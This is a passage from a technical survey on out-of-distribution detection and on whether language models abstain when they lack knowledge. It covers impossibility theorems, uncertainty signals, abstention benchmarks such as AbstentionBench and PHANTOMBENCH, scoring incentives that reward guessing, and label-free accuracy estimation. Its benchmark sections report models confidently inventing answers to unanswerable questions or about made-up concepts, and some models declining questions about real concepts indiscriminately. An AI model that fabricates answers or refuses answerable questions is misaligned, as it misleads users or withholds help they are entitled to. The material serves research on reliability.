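In the earlier example, familiar inputs follow N(0,1) and OOD inputs follow N(2,1). If α is 50%, the best rule rejects every x above 1. If α is 1%, it rejects only x above 3.3. A developer who uses the threshold of 1 when α is really 1% gets an error rate of 15.9%, when 0.95% was possible. Even someone who knew both distributions exactly could not choose the best threshold without knowing α. The rule with the 0.95% error rate still accepts 90% of the OOD inputs, so a detector can have a low overall error rate and miss most OOD inputs.

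AUROC depends on neither a threshold nor α, but Fang and colleagues proved a similar result for it. Suppose D_out produces only one photograph, which D_in also produces now and then. The best ranking puts that photograph last. If it could be either photograph A or photograph B, no single ranking is best in both cases, and we can't tell from the training sample which photograph to expect.

Garov and Chaudhuri point out that overlap is less of an obstacle if the developer knows α in advance. The algorithm then only has to approach the lowest risk for that α, and some families with overlap become learnable. But developers rarely know α before deployment.

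### Distributions that do not overlap

Detection can fail even if no input could come from both distributions. Suppose there are 1,000 possible inputs, of which half are ID, and nobody knows which half. Within each half, all inputs are equally common. A developer draws 100 training inputs from the ID half. Some repeat, so the number of different ones is about

500 · (1 − (1 − 1/500)^100) ≈ 91

About 409 ID inputs and 500 OOD inputs remain unseen, and nothing distinguishes the two groups. Rejecting every unseen input catches all the OOD inputs but also rejects 82% of ID inputs, while accepting every unseen input catches no OOD inputs. Any rule in between does no better than chance on the unseen inputs. To accept 95% of ID inputs, the detector has to accept about 94% of the unseen inputs, so its FPR@95 is 94%. Its AUROC is 0.59, and its whole advantage over guessing comes from inputs it has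 memorised.

More data would solve this problem. After 1,000 draws, a detector that rejects every unseen input rejects only 14% of ID inputs, and after 2,500 draws it rejects less than 1%. But the number of draws required grows with the number of possible inputs. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers with 256 possible values each, so there are about 10^7,398 possible images.

Garov and Chaudhuri's no-free-lunch theorem is a general version of this example. It applies to families that allow every division of arbitrarily large sets of inputs into ID and OOD, and every way of spreading probability within each part. For an algorithm that uses N training examples, take 3N inputs and make a random 2N of them ID. The sample contains at most N different inputs, so at least half of the ID inputs remain unseen. Rejecting the unseen inputs costs at least (1 − α)/2, and accepting them costs α. No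 algorithm can therefore guarantee an expected risk below

min{α, (1 − α)/2}

however large N is. This floor is highest when α is one third, where it is also one third. When α is 1%, the floor is only 1%, but a detector that accepts everything already achieves that.

Restricting the detector to simple rules doesn't solve the problem. One measure of a set of rules' complexity is its VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that the rules can divide into two groups in every possible way. A finite VC dimension is enough for learning in ordinary classification, but Fang and colleagues proved that it is not enough for OOD detection over all non-overlapping pairs. Their proof assumes that every input is rejected by at least one rule and that there is no limit to how many inputs a rule can accept. For fully connected networks that use confidence or energy as the score, they found that detection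 is learnable over these pairs only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet that condition, but there are 10^7,398 of them, so this doesn't help in practice.

Fang and colleagues had conjectured that a finite VC dimension would be enough for OOD detection to be learnable if the available rules always included a perfect one. Garov and Chaudhuri disproved this using rules that each accept every number from 0 to 1 except one. A single labelled OOD example would reveal the excluded number, but ID examples alone leave infinitely many candidates, however many the developer collects. If the ID and OOD distributions can be any non-overlapping pair, no algorithm can guarantee an expected risk below α(1 − α), even if it can use any rule.

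### Assumptions that make detection possible

Now suppose that the 1,000 inputs are the numbers from 1 to 1,000, and the developer knows that the ID half is an unbroken run of 500. The detector can accept everything between the smallest and largest training examples. With the same 100 draws, it accepts no OOD inputs and rejects about 2% of ID inputs. The improvement comes from the developer's knowledge that any number between two ID numbers is also ID.

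This detector accepts an input only if it could not be OOD under any pair that fits both the sample and the assumptions. Garov and Chaudhuri used this principle to work out which assumptions are sufficient. In some cases, which they call uniformly learnable, the developer can calculate in advance how many examples will achieve a given error rate. In others, which they call non-uniformly learnable, the algorithm always reaches that rate after finitely many examples, but no fixed number is enough for every pair in the family.

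| Assumption | Non-uniformly learnable? | Uniformly learnable? |
|---|---|---|
| No overlap | No | No |
| A gap of known size between ID and OOD inputs | Yes | Yes, if the ID inputs lie in a region of known maximum width |
| No overlap, and the ID or OOD density is smooth to a known degree | Yes | Yes, under the same condition |
| No overlap, and the ID region is convex | Not in two or more dimensions | Not in two or more dimensions |
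| As above, and the ID distribution has a density | Yes | Not in two or more dimensions |

If the gap τ is known, the detector accepts any input within τ of a training example. It never accepts an OOD input, and it rejects fewer ID inputs as the training examples fill the ID region. Fang and colleagues note that a detector based on distance to the nearest training examples also works in this setting, if the input space is bounded and closed and the ID classes are learnable.

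This can take a very large number of training examples. Suppose ID inputs are spread evenly over a cube whose sides are ten times the gap. Covering the cube takes at least 32 examples in two dimensions and nearly four billion in ten, because each example covers a much smaller share of the volume. Distance-based detectors are practical only because real images, or the features a network computes from them, occupy a much smaller part of the space than evenly spread inputs would.

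A detector can work without a fixed gap between ID and OOD inputs if either density is smooth, meaning that it doesn't change abruptly. If the OOD density is smooth and is zero at every ID input, few OOD inputs can lie very close to a training example, so the detector can accept a small neighbourhood of each example. If the ID density is smooth, the detector can estimate it and accept only regions where it is high, rejecting the few ID inputs that lie elsewhere. This is one of the few positive results for near-OOD inputs, for which Fang and colleagues left the theory open. But it still requires that no input could come from both distributions, so it doesn't cover X-rays from two similar hospitals.

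Convexity alone is not enough because ID inputs can concentrate on the edge of a convex region. If 99% of them lie exactly on the edge of a disc and the rest lie inside it, the smallest convex region around any finite sample is a polygon. The polygon touches the edge only at its corners, so it misses nearly all of that 99%. A distribution with a density can't concentrate on an edge, which is why the extra assumption in the table helps.

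Fang and colleagues found another sufficient condition. ID and OOD inputs must not overlap, and together they must cover the whole input space without being too rare or too common anywhere. The available rules must also have limited complexity and include a perfect one. OOD inputs then occur everywhere that ID inputs do not, so a rule will work if it fits the training sample and accepts as little else as possible. Probably no camera meets this condition, because most possible arrangements of pixels look like noise that a camera would never capture.

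*Surprises in Proper Positive-Only Learning* (Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) connects OOD detection to the older problem of learning a category from examples of its members alone. If the ID region is a rectangle with sides parallel to the axes, the detector can accept the smallest such rectangle around the training examples. If the region is everything on one side of a straight line, or of a flat boundary in higher dimensions, no algorithm can guarantee success, although this is one of the easiest problems when the examples come from both sides. The two cases differ because rectangles intersect in another rectangle, while half-planes can intersect in polygons with any number of sides. The known condition for learnability is that the regions formed by finite intersections have a finite VC dimension.

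Ben-David and colleagues' new result concerns algorithms that must choose one of the candidate regions. Suppose the candidates are {1}, {2}, and every set containing 1, 2 and one larger number. If the sample contains many 1s and 2s, the safe answer is {1, 2}, which is not a candidate. The algorithm can instead choose {1, 2, n}, picking n at random from a long list of larger numbers, so that it is unlikely to accept any particular OOD input. In ordinary learning, any candidate that fits enough examples will do. For OOD detection, they prove that some problems are learnable by a deterministic algorithm but not by one that always picks a candidate that fits the sample, so a good fit to familiar data is not enough to make a good detector.

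### Unlabelled data from deployment

Once a system is in use, developers can collect its inputs without labelling them. In the original example of 1,000 inputs, if α is 10%, each ID input appears about 180 times among 100,000 inputs from deployment, and each OOD input about 20 times. If the developer knows that inputs within each half are equally common, they can separate the halves by counting how often each input appears.

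Photographs almost never repeat exactly, so *How Does Unlabeled Data Provably Help Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (Du, Fang and colleagues, 2024) compares gradients instead. A gradient describes how a classifier's parameters would have to change to fit an input better. The researchers first train a classifier on labelled ID images. For each deployment image, they compute the gradient using the classifier's own predicted label, then subtract the average gradient of the training images. They find the direction in which these differences are largest overall, and treat images that lie far out in that direction as probable outliers. They then train a second classifier to separate these from the labelled ID images.

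The filter provably puts few images on the wrong side if there is enough training and deployment data, the first classifier can fit familiar data well, and the deployment mixture differs enough from the training distribution. In an experiment with CIFAR-100 as the familiar collection, 10% of the deployment images came from one of five other collections. The average FPR@95 was 1.9%, compared with 42.8% for the best detector that used only ID data. The filter doesn't have to be very accurate. With textures as the OOD images, it missed 30% of them, but the final detector accepted only 5.7%.

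The OOD test images came from the same collection as the unlabelled ones, so the detector had in effect trained on the kind of image it had to detect. The test is therefore fair only for a shift that has already started.

Du and colleagues also assume that familiar inputs keep their training distribution after deployment. Without some such assumption, unlabelled data can be ambiguous. Suppose a detector flags the 5% of familiar inputs with the most unusual scores, and after deployment it flags 14.5% of all inputs. This could mean that 10% of inputs are now OOD and the detector flags all of them, or that there are no OOD inputs and unusual-looking familiar ones have become more common. *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) proves that these two situations can produce identical unlabelled data, so any method that adjusts the threshold without labels must treat them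 alike. If it keeps false alarms at 5% when there are no OOD inputs, it catches only about a third of the OOD inputs when 10% of inputs are OOD. A person could tell the two situations apart by looking at a few dozen flagged inputs, since about 69% of them would be OOD in the first and none in the second. A similar ambiguity limits attempts to estimate accuracy without labels.

### Certifying a whole batch

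A developer may care less about where the inputs came from than about whether the classifier labels them correctly. Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2024), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, study algorithms that receive labelled training examples and an unlabelled batch from deployment. The algorithm either rejects the batch or accepts it and supplies a classifier. It must meet two requirements, each with high probability:

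- If it accepts, the classifier's error rate on the deployment distribution is at most ε.
- If the deployment inputs have the same distribution as the training inputs, it accepts.

Suppose a classifier separates cats from dogs by weight, and the correct rule is known to be a single cut-off. In the training data, every animal under 4 kg is a cat and every animal over 6 kg is a dog, so the cut-off must lie between 4 and 6 kg. If only 1% of a large new batch falls in that range, any cut-off within it misclassifies at most 1% of the batch. The algorithm can then accept the batch, even if it consists mostly of 60 kg mastiffs, which a good OOD detector would flag. If 30% of the animals weigh between 4 and 6 kg, the algorithm should reject the batch.

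For more complicated rules, Klivans and colleagues compare moments, which are averages of products of the input values. The algorithm rejects the batch if its moments differ too much from those of the training distribution. Otherwise it fits a polynomial of degree k to the training labels and classifies inputs by its sign. The squared difference between two such polynomials is a polynomial of degree at most 2k, so its average depends only on moments up to degree 2k. If those moments match, two polynomials that nearly agree on the training distribution also nearly agree on the batch. The method works when the correct rule lies between two polynomials that are close on the training distribution, which is true of small decision trees and some other simple rules.

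These guarantees make no assumptions about the deployment inputs, but they require knowledge of the training distribution, for example that it is Gaussian. For some kinds of rule, including convex regions, certification provably takes far more computation than ordinary learning. *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues, 2025) gives the first efficient algorithms of this kind for neural networks, provided that extreme values are sufficiently rare in the training distribution. The fastest version covers networks with one hidden layer, which are much simpler than modern image classifiers.

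The labels can also change in ways that can't be detected from the inputs. Let λ be the lowest sum of training error and deployment error for any single rule in the class. Klivans and colleagues prove that no algorithm can guarantee an error much below a constant multiple of λ, and nobody can measure λ without labels from deployment. In the earlier example where "cat" and "dog" swap meanings, the algorithm accepts the batch, but any rule that was right before is now wrong, so λ is 1 and the guarantee is useless. Airplanes sent to a cat-dog classifier also raise λ, since neither label is correct.

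A certificate for a batch doesn't identify which answers are wrong. *Reliable learning in challenging environments* (Balcan et al., 2023) gives a guarantee for single predictions, under any shift in the inputs. The method answers only if all the rules that fit the training data give the same answer, and otherwise abstains. In the weight example, it labels a 60 kg animal "dog" and abstains at 5 kg. But the guarantee holds only if the correct rule is one of those considered, so the method can certify a wrong answer, such as "dog" for a 7 kg fox. It would probably certify very few predictions from large neural networks, because networks that fit the same training data often give different answers on other inputs.

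### What a developer can still build

Fang and colleagues conclude that nobody should expect one OOD detection algorithm to work everywhere, and that different situations call for different algorithms. The impossibility theorems concern the worst pair in a family, so they don't imply that a particular detector will fail on a particular shift. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical detectors may succeed because real data and benchmarks are better behaved than this worst case. But the theorems do rule out a guarantee for every shift based on familiar data alone, even with a larger network or a new score.

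The positive results are more useful to developers who know roughly what shift to expect. A hospital that plans to replace its scanner can obtain images from the new model before installing it, and check whether their features are far enough from those of the old images for a distance-based detector to work. The developers of a cat-flap camera can do the same with pictures of foxes. Developers can't measure such a gap using familiar images alone, and a gap between cats and foxes is no evidence of a gap between cats and other animals.

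## Whether language models recognise what they do not know

A cat-dog classifier has two possible answers and a training set that its developers can inspect, so an airplane clearly belongs to neither class. A general-purpose language model can produce any text as an answer, and its developers mostly don't disclose the vast collections they train it on. Outsiders therefore usually can't tell whether a question is OOD. Often this matters little, because a model may answer a strangely worded question correctly and get an ordinary question about an obscure person wrong. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) lists prompts unlike the training data as only one cause of false answers, alongside facts too rare to learn and errors in the training text. Users need to know whether a model can answer a question reliably, and whether it will abstain when it can't.

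### Signals of uncertainty

A language model writes its answer one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word, and assigns each token a probability. The simplest uncertainty score combines these into the perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ log p(token))

where N is the number of tokens. Perplexity is 1 if every token had a probability of 100%, and it rises as the tokens become less likely. It measures confidence in the wording as well as in the fact. If a model is 90% sure of a date but divides that evenly between "12 May", "May 12" and "the 12th of May", no version gets more than 30%.

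Later training can also distort these probabilities. GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after its initial training on text, but less so after reinforcement learning. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) compared successive training stages of four open models. Overconfidence on multiple-choice questions rose by 9.3 percentage points when developers trained the models on preferences between answers, while accuracy barely changed. Temperature scaling removed nearly all of the difference between the stages.

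Users can also ask a model how confident it is, without access to its internal numbers. But the models Moon tested nearly always reported confidence close to the maximum. In a related method, P(True), the user shows the model its own answer, asks whether the answer is correct, and measures the probability of the reply "True".

Another signal is agreement among repeated answers. Semantic entropy groups the answers by meaning and measures how evenly they are spread across the groups. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, it gave three different dates, all wrong, which an agreement check would flag. But a model that has learned a common misconception may repeat the same wrong answer every time.

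Researchers can also train a probe, a small classifier that uses the model's internal numbers to predict whether an answer is right. *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe that uses two kinds of measurement. The first is how strongly the layers thought to store facts change the model's representation of a question. The second is how closely that representation resembles those of questions the model answered correctly. The table compares signals for Gemma-3-4B, a small open model. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one.

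| Signal | Science questions (SciQ) | Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | Maths word problems (GSM8K) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.75 | 0.44 | 0.55 |
| P(True) | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.52 |
| Probe | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.71 |

Agreement did worse than guessing on TruthfulQA, as one would expect if the model repeats misconceptions consistently. The probe did best throughout, but Xu and colleagues trained it on right and wrong answers from the same collections as the test questions, which gave it an advantage. A probe is a classifier, so it may fail on questions unlike those it was trained on.

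P(True) seems to work better in larger models, though its performance also varies with the questions. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) used it with Qwen3-14B in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* and got an AUROC of 0.779 on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, but only 0.648 on NQ-Open, a set of questions people had typed into a search engine.

### Unanswerable questions

Some questions have no good answer however much a model knows. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) combines 20 datasets with more than 35,000 such questions, mixed with answerable ones. One asks how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram, without giving the dog's weight. Others rest on a false premise or ask about something nobody knows. For three of the datasets, the researchers deleted necessary facts from maths and science problems. These questions need not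 look unusual, so even a perfect OOD detector might accept them.

The researchers measured how often each of 20 models abstained when it should, counting a request for the missing detail or a clear statement of doubt as abstaining. The rate was nearly perfect on one set of known unknowns and close to zero on a set of medical questions. Increasing the size of Llama 3.1 from 8 billion to 405 billion parameters barely changed the rate.

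Training models to reason step by step made them worse at abstaining from questions they couldn't answer. Two reasoning models abstained 24% less on average than the models they were built from. They abstained less even on maths and science, where they answered more of the solvable problems correctly. They often invented facts missing from the question. Their reasoning often included doubts, but their final answers were definite. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) also reports that reasoning models represent internally whether a problem can be solved, but fail to abstain when it can't. So part of the problem is how a model turns what it has computed into an answer. This may be why a system prompt describing when to abstain helped both ordinary and reasoning models.

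The models in AbstentionBench date from 2024 and early 2025, and the language model that judged whether they had abstained was right on only 88% of a hand-labelled sample. The benchmark is therefore less reliable as a measure of how often current models fail than as evidence that more capable models don't automatically abstain better.

### Invented concepts

More recently, Jung and Gonen (2026) tested models with questions about things that don't exist. For *PHANTOMBENCH*, they recombined parts of real names and technical terms to make 62,411 plausible concepts, such as "entermolecule chemistry" and the "Delta Air train crash". They kept a concept only if it appeared nowhere in a collection of 3.4 billion documents. A model that explains one of these concepts without doubting that it exists has made up the explanation.

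The table shows how often some of the 23 models failed to abstain on invented terms.

| Model | "Does X exist?" | "What does X mean?" |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.3% | 26.4% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 33.3% | 87.3% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, medium reasoning | 2.4% | 41.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.3% | 33.2% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 6.3% | 41.6% |

Gemini 3.6 Flash, the newest model in the study, did slightly worse than Gemini 2.5 Flash on both questions. All five models were much better at expressing doubt about a concept when asked whether it existed than when the question presupposed that it did. A model can therefore have enough information to reject a concept and still define it.

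More reasoning did not always hurt. On the question about meaning, GPT-OSS made something up 54.8% of the time at its low reasoning setting and 41.0% at medium. These figures exclude responses that ran out of space before reaching an answer. This differs from the pattern in AbstentionBench, so the effect of reasoning probably depends on the model and the kind of question.

Jung and Gonen propose invented concepts as a stand-in for rare real ones, which are harder to collect and check. They compared how often models declined to answer across 64 combinations of model, question type and dataset. The rates for invented concepts correlated at 0.777 with those for rare concepts, but only at 0.306 with those for common ones. This is good evidence that models treat invented and rare concepts alike. It doesn't establish how often models are wrong about rare concepts, because a rare concept has a true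 answer that the model may know. The models that made up answers least often also tended to decline more questions about real concepts, so some of their apparent caution was indiscriminate.

Web search often helps a model recognise that a term is invented, because the search finds nothing. Jung and Gonen point out that it helps less with rare terms that return a few results, and that some hospitals and security agencies can't let a model search the web.

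*Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (Şenol, Bernard and Liu, 2026) tested 14 models on 3,000 questions about invented entities, events after the training cutoff, obscure facts, and details missing from a supplied document. The models' combined scores for restraint (declining to answer) and calibration ranged from 0.31 to 0.81 out of 1. Nearly all the models could find a fact when a document contained it, so reading ability does not explain the range. Models that declined to answer more often were not reliably better calibrated when they did answer.

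### Why training and grading encourage guessing

Kalai and colleagues, three of whom worked at OpenAI, offer an explanation in two parts. The first concerns a base model, which has learned only to imitate a large body of text. Such a model can also serve as a true-or-false classifier, if one accepts a statement whenever the model gives it a high enough probability. Producing only true statements is therefore at least as hard as telling true ones from false ones. For a calibrated base model, and when false statements far outnumber true ones, the relation is roughly

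rate of false statements ≥ 2 × rate of classification errors

where the classifier faces an even mix of true and false statements. If a person's birthday never appears in the training text, no classifier can do better than chance, which is an error rate of nearly 50%. The bound on false statements is then close to 100%.

The share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text is a good estimate of how many relevant facts are missing from it. If 20% of the birthdays appear only once, a base model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. A program can still avoid false answers entirely if it looks up a fixed list of questions in a database and replies "I don't know" to everything else.

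Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model has a 30% chance of being right, guessing earns it 0.3 points on average and abstaining earns none, so developers who select for high scores also select for guessing. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth gave partial credit, but its grading instructions could still lead graders to score "I don't know" below a fair answer containing a falsehood.

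They propose stating a confidence threshold t in each question. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t). A model with probability p of being right then expects

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t)

which is positive only if p is above t. With t = 0.75 the penalty is 3 points (the preprint misprints it as 2), so the model that is 30% sure expects to lose 1.8 points by guessing.

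### Training models to abstain

To test the effect of the reward, Terven and colleagues trained copies of three small and mid-sized models by reinforcement learning in an early phase of their work, some with a reward only for right answers and others with a penalty for wrong ones. Under scoring that deducted points for wrong answers, the copies trained with the penalty scored higher than the others for every model, on both TriviaQA and NQ-Open. This supports Kalai and colleagues, though training on a scoring rule would be expected to raise the score under that rule. However, in five of the six combinations of model and dataset, even the copies trained with the penalty scored less than they would have by never answering.

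In the main experiment, Qwen3-14B had to answer only when its confidence was at least 65% or 85%, thresholds the researchers had not used in training. They compared reinforcement learning with a separate selector, a copy of the model trained to judge whether the original model's answers were right.

| Method | TriviaQA: answered / wrong | NQ-Open: answered / wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, told the threshold | 79.4% / 42.9% | 57.1% / 74.1% |
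| Best reinforcement-learning version | 27.6% / 22.1% | 10.0% / 48.5% |
| Original model, calibrated P(True) | 20.2% / 23.0% | 10.7% / 63.6% |
| Trained selector | 30.9% / 14.5% | 9.5% / 43.0% |

The "wrong" figures are shares of the questions answered. The selector was trained on questions from TriviaQA. On that dataset, it let through more answers than P(True), and a smaller share of them were wrong. On NQ-Open it was the best of the four, but answering no questions would have scored higher. Automatic grading had marked some right answers as wrong, and correcting a sample of these by hand did not clearly change either result.

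Reinforcement learning made the model much more cautious, but no variation in the training recipe consistently improved results. The reward may be part of the reason. The method compares several sampled responses to the same question. If all of them are answers rather than abstentions, a higher threshold lowers every reward by the same amount, and the model learns nothing from the comparison about when to abstain.

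Kalai and colleagues' proposal also assumes that models will follow a stated threshold. Moon tested this on 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At a threshold of 75%, adding the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed the rate by less than one percentage point. Without it, the models abstained slightly less at the higher threshold. The models barely responded to the threshold even when the prompt gave them the probability that their answer was right. A high abstention rate can therefore result from the prompt's wording and be little evidence of what the model knows.

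Moon then trained one of the models on prompts with thresholds of 50% and 90%. At an unseen threshold of 30%, it answered fewer questions than at 50%, the opposite of what the rule requires. At 75% it answered 1% of questions, but adding the instruction "Keep your reply to a few words" raised this to over 90%. After training on four thresholds, the model answered more questions at lower thresholds, as the rule requires, but that instruction still affected how many it answered.

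*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), the *Nature* version of Kalai, Nachum and colleagues' argument, added a test of four frontier models, which were told to answer only if their confidence met a given threshold. According to Moon, all four abstained more as the threshold rose, yet at 75% and 90% they all scored lower than if they had never answered. Under this scoring rule, that means fewer than 75% and 90% of their answers, respectively, were correct, so they did not abstain enough.

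### Conformal abstention

If a model doesn't follow a threshold reliably, developers can apply one outside the model. Conformal abstention sets this threshold using questions with known answers. Suppose a developer has 999 such questions and wants the model to answer half of all new ones. The developer ranks the 999 by the model's uncertainty and lets the model answer a new question only if its uncertainty is no higher than it was on the 500th. A new question from the same source is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking, so the model has a 50% chance of answering it.

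Xu and colleagues extend this to a bound on accuracy. Suppose the model got 400 of the 999 questions right, including 300 of the 500 it would have answered. It was right on 60% of those 500, and their formula gives a new answer at least a 59.8% chance of being right. The formula treats the model's overall accuracy on the 999 questions as exact, so the true chance could be somewhat lower if the sample is small. A better uncertainty score helps by putting more of the right answers below the threshold.

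The method assumes exchangeability, meaning that the new question could have been any of the calibration questions. It needs no assumption about how the language model works, but its guarantee no longer holds if users start asking different kinds of questions. Moon calibrated P(True) on TriviaQA and applied it to PopQA, which includes many obscure subjects. With a threshold of 75%, the models answered 29% of the questions and were right on fewer than 75% of them. Calibrating on PopQA and testing on TriviaQA made the models too cautious.

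Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *SHIFT-JEV*, tested models that choose from a list of options, such as where to route a customer's message. They aimed for an error rate of at most 10% on the inputs the models answered, and ran 27 tests on shifted data for each of two models. With a standard conformal method, the error rate exceeded 10% in 14 tests of the smaller model and 9 of the larger. Shift was not the only reason, because the method is designed to include the right option in a set of plausible ones, not to limit errors among the answers given.

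When a procedure that certifies the error rate directly was combined with a learned uncertainty score, the error rate exceeded the target in only 5 and 3 tests. But Saeed and colleagues note that no such procedure can give a guarantee for an unseen shift. On banking requests and financial tweets, 30% to 60% of even the 5% of answers in which the smaller model was most confident were wrong, so almost no threshold on that score would have been strict enough.

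### General models as detectors for narrow ones

The impossibility results for OOD detection concern detectors that learn only from familiar data. A general-purpose model has also learned from other data, which is the best reason to think that unfamiliar inputs can sometimes be detected. For example, a cat-dog classifier cannot output "airplane", but a vision-language model, which has learned from images and text together, can recognise an airplane and flag the picture before the classifier labels it.

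The detector based on CLIP works very well when unfamiliar pictures are obviously different from the familiar ones. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar collection, it rejected almost every handwritten digit but accepted more than a third of the pictures from CIFAR-100. Newer models that can describe a picture in detail probably do better on such close cases than CLIP, which dates from 2021.

Saeed and colleagues ran a similar test with text. They asked models to sort customer requests into 15 kinds or choose "none of the above". Half of the test requests belonged to none of the 15, so always choosing "none of the above" would have scored 50%. Without further training, a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters chose correctly 86.8% of the time, and one with 0.6 billion did so 68.0% of the time.

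Giving the model this option matters. In another test, on different tasks, the researchers deleted the correct answer and gave the model no option to reject the rest. The fine-tuned larger model, using the learned uncertainty score, abstained on only 17.2% of the questions, although every remaining answer was wrong. A developer who uses a general model as a detector should therefore ask it directly whether an input belongs to any of the classes, and not rely on its confidence in choosing between them.

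Unfamiliar specialist images are harder to detect. The general image model DINOv2 caught almost every picture unrelated to colon tissue, but it was worse than the colon classifier's own confidence at catching unfamiliar types of tissue. DINOv2 learned without text, so this is only indirect evidence about vision-language models, but a model that has not learned to distinguish the tissue types would probably have the same trouble. Naming what an image shows also would not reveal every shift that matters. A vision-language model could correctly describe an image from a new hospital as a chest X-ray, and the pneumonia classifier could still fail on it because it had learned to recognise the hospitals in its training data.

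## Measuring accuracy after deployment, without labels and with them

A hospital deciding whether to keep using a chest X-ray classifier needs to know how often the classifier is wrong on the hospital's patients. Flagging unfamiliar images one at a time doesn't measure this error rate, and new images usually arrive without confirmed diagnoses. The hospital can try to estimate accuracy from the unlabelled images, or it can pay doctors to label some of them.

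### What unlabelled inputs leave open

Suppose a screening test flags 90% of sick people and 10% of healthy people, and 10% of those tested are sick. The test is right 90% of the time and flags 18% of people. Half of the people it flags are sick, and so are 1.2% of the people it doesn't flag. After deployment, the share of people it flags rises to 50%, and nobody knows who is sick.

Under covariate shift, a flag means the same as before. Half of the flagged people are sick and 98.8% of the others are healthy, so

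accuracy = 0.5 × 50% + 0.5 × 98.8% = 74.4%

Under label shift, the test still flags 90% of sick people and 10% of healthy people. If it now flags half of all people, then half of them must be sick, and its accuracy is still 90%.

The unlabelled data are identical in the two cases, so even a million more test results would not show which case is true. Without either assumption, the accuracy could be anything from 0% to 100%. It would be 0% if every flagged person were healthy and everyone else were sick.

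Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) proved in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that no single method of estimating accuracy from unlabeled data can work for every kind of shift. Even someone who knows the exact training distribution and the exact frequency of each input in deployment can work out the accuracy of an arbitrary classifier only if their assumptions about the shift leave a single possibility for P(Y|X), the probability of each label given the input. Anyone who knew P(Y|X) could also write down the best possible classifier, so estimating accuracy is in general as hard as finding that classifier.

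Diagnosing a few dozen flagged people would give enough labels to tell the two cases in the example apart, if one of the two assumptions is true. Among flagged people, 50% are sick under covariate shift and 90% under label shift.

### Thresholded confidence

The simplest estimate of accuracy without labels is the model's average confidence, which is usually too high after a shift.

Garg and colleagues propose average thresholded confidence, which estimates the error rate by counting the answers below a confidence threshold instead of averaging confidence. Suppose the cat-dog classifier gets 60 of 1,000 held-out photographs wrong. The developer sets the threshold so that exactly 60 of those photographs fall below it, say at 71%. If 150 of 1,000 photographs from a new source fall below 71%, the estimated error rate there is 15%. The method works as long as the number of photographs below the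 threshold still matches the number of errors, even if they aren't the same photographs the classifier gets wrong.

The table gives the average gap, in percentage points, between estimated and true accuracy in Garg and colleagues' experiments. They applied temperature scaling first. The agreement column covers a method that compares two models.

| Shift | Average confidence | Agreement | Thresholded confidence |
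|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, natural shifts | 6.0 | 6.2 | 2.2 |
| Satellite images, natural shifts | 12.8 | 5.7 | 2.7 |
| Amazon reviews, natural shifts | 2.4 | 17.9 | 1.6 |
| Living things, same kinds as in training | 10.5 | 9.9 | 4.0 |
| Living things, new kinds within each class | 26.1 | 23.5 | 14.5 |

An error of two or three points is small enough for many decisions. But in the test in the last row, each class contained kinds of living thing that were missing from training, as if a classifier had learned "dog" from some breeds and was then tested on others. Thresholded confidence was still the best of the three methods, but its average error was 14.5 points, which could easily hide a serious failure.

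Garg and colleagues also analysed a simple model in which a linear classifier uses one reliable feature and one shortcut. If only the shortcut's relation to the label changes, thresholded confidence converges on the true accuracy. If the reliable feature's values become less extreme, so that more inputs lie near the class boundary, the method can overestimate accuracy. A developer who has only unlabelled inputs can't generally tell which of these changes has happened.

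### Agreement between models

Another method trains two copies of a model from different random starting points and uses their rate of disagreement on new inputs as the estimated error rate. When the copies disagree, at least one must be wrong, but the method misses errors where both give the same wrong answer.

With two classes and two equally accurate copies, the method gives the right error rate only when the copies share half their errors. Suppose each copy is wrong on 20 of 100 pictures. If they share 10 of those errors, they disagree on the 20 pictures that only one of them gets wrong, and the estimate is exactly right. If they share 15 errors, they disagree on only 10 pictures, and the estimate is half the true error rate. If their errors are independent, they share about four and disagree on about 32, so the estimate is too high.

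Training on labelled data from the old source doesn't ensure that this proportion holds on a new one. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (Zang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) points out that copies with the same design and training data may make the same mistakes under shift. That may be why agreement did so badly on Amazon reviews, where the classifiers were fine-tuned versions of one pretrained language model.

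### Newer estimates and their assumptions

Overall accuracy can hide failure on a rare class. A screening test that flags nobody is 90% accurate if 10% of people are sick. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues, 2026) describes MOVAL, a tool that addresses this by adjusting confidence separately for each class and combining several confidence scores. It can estimate measures such as sensitivity, the share of sick people that a test catches. Across six tasks and 6,572 test settings, its estimation error was lower than that of earlier methods, by 43% on real-world classification and by more than half on segmentation (outlining objects such as brain lesions in an image).

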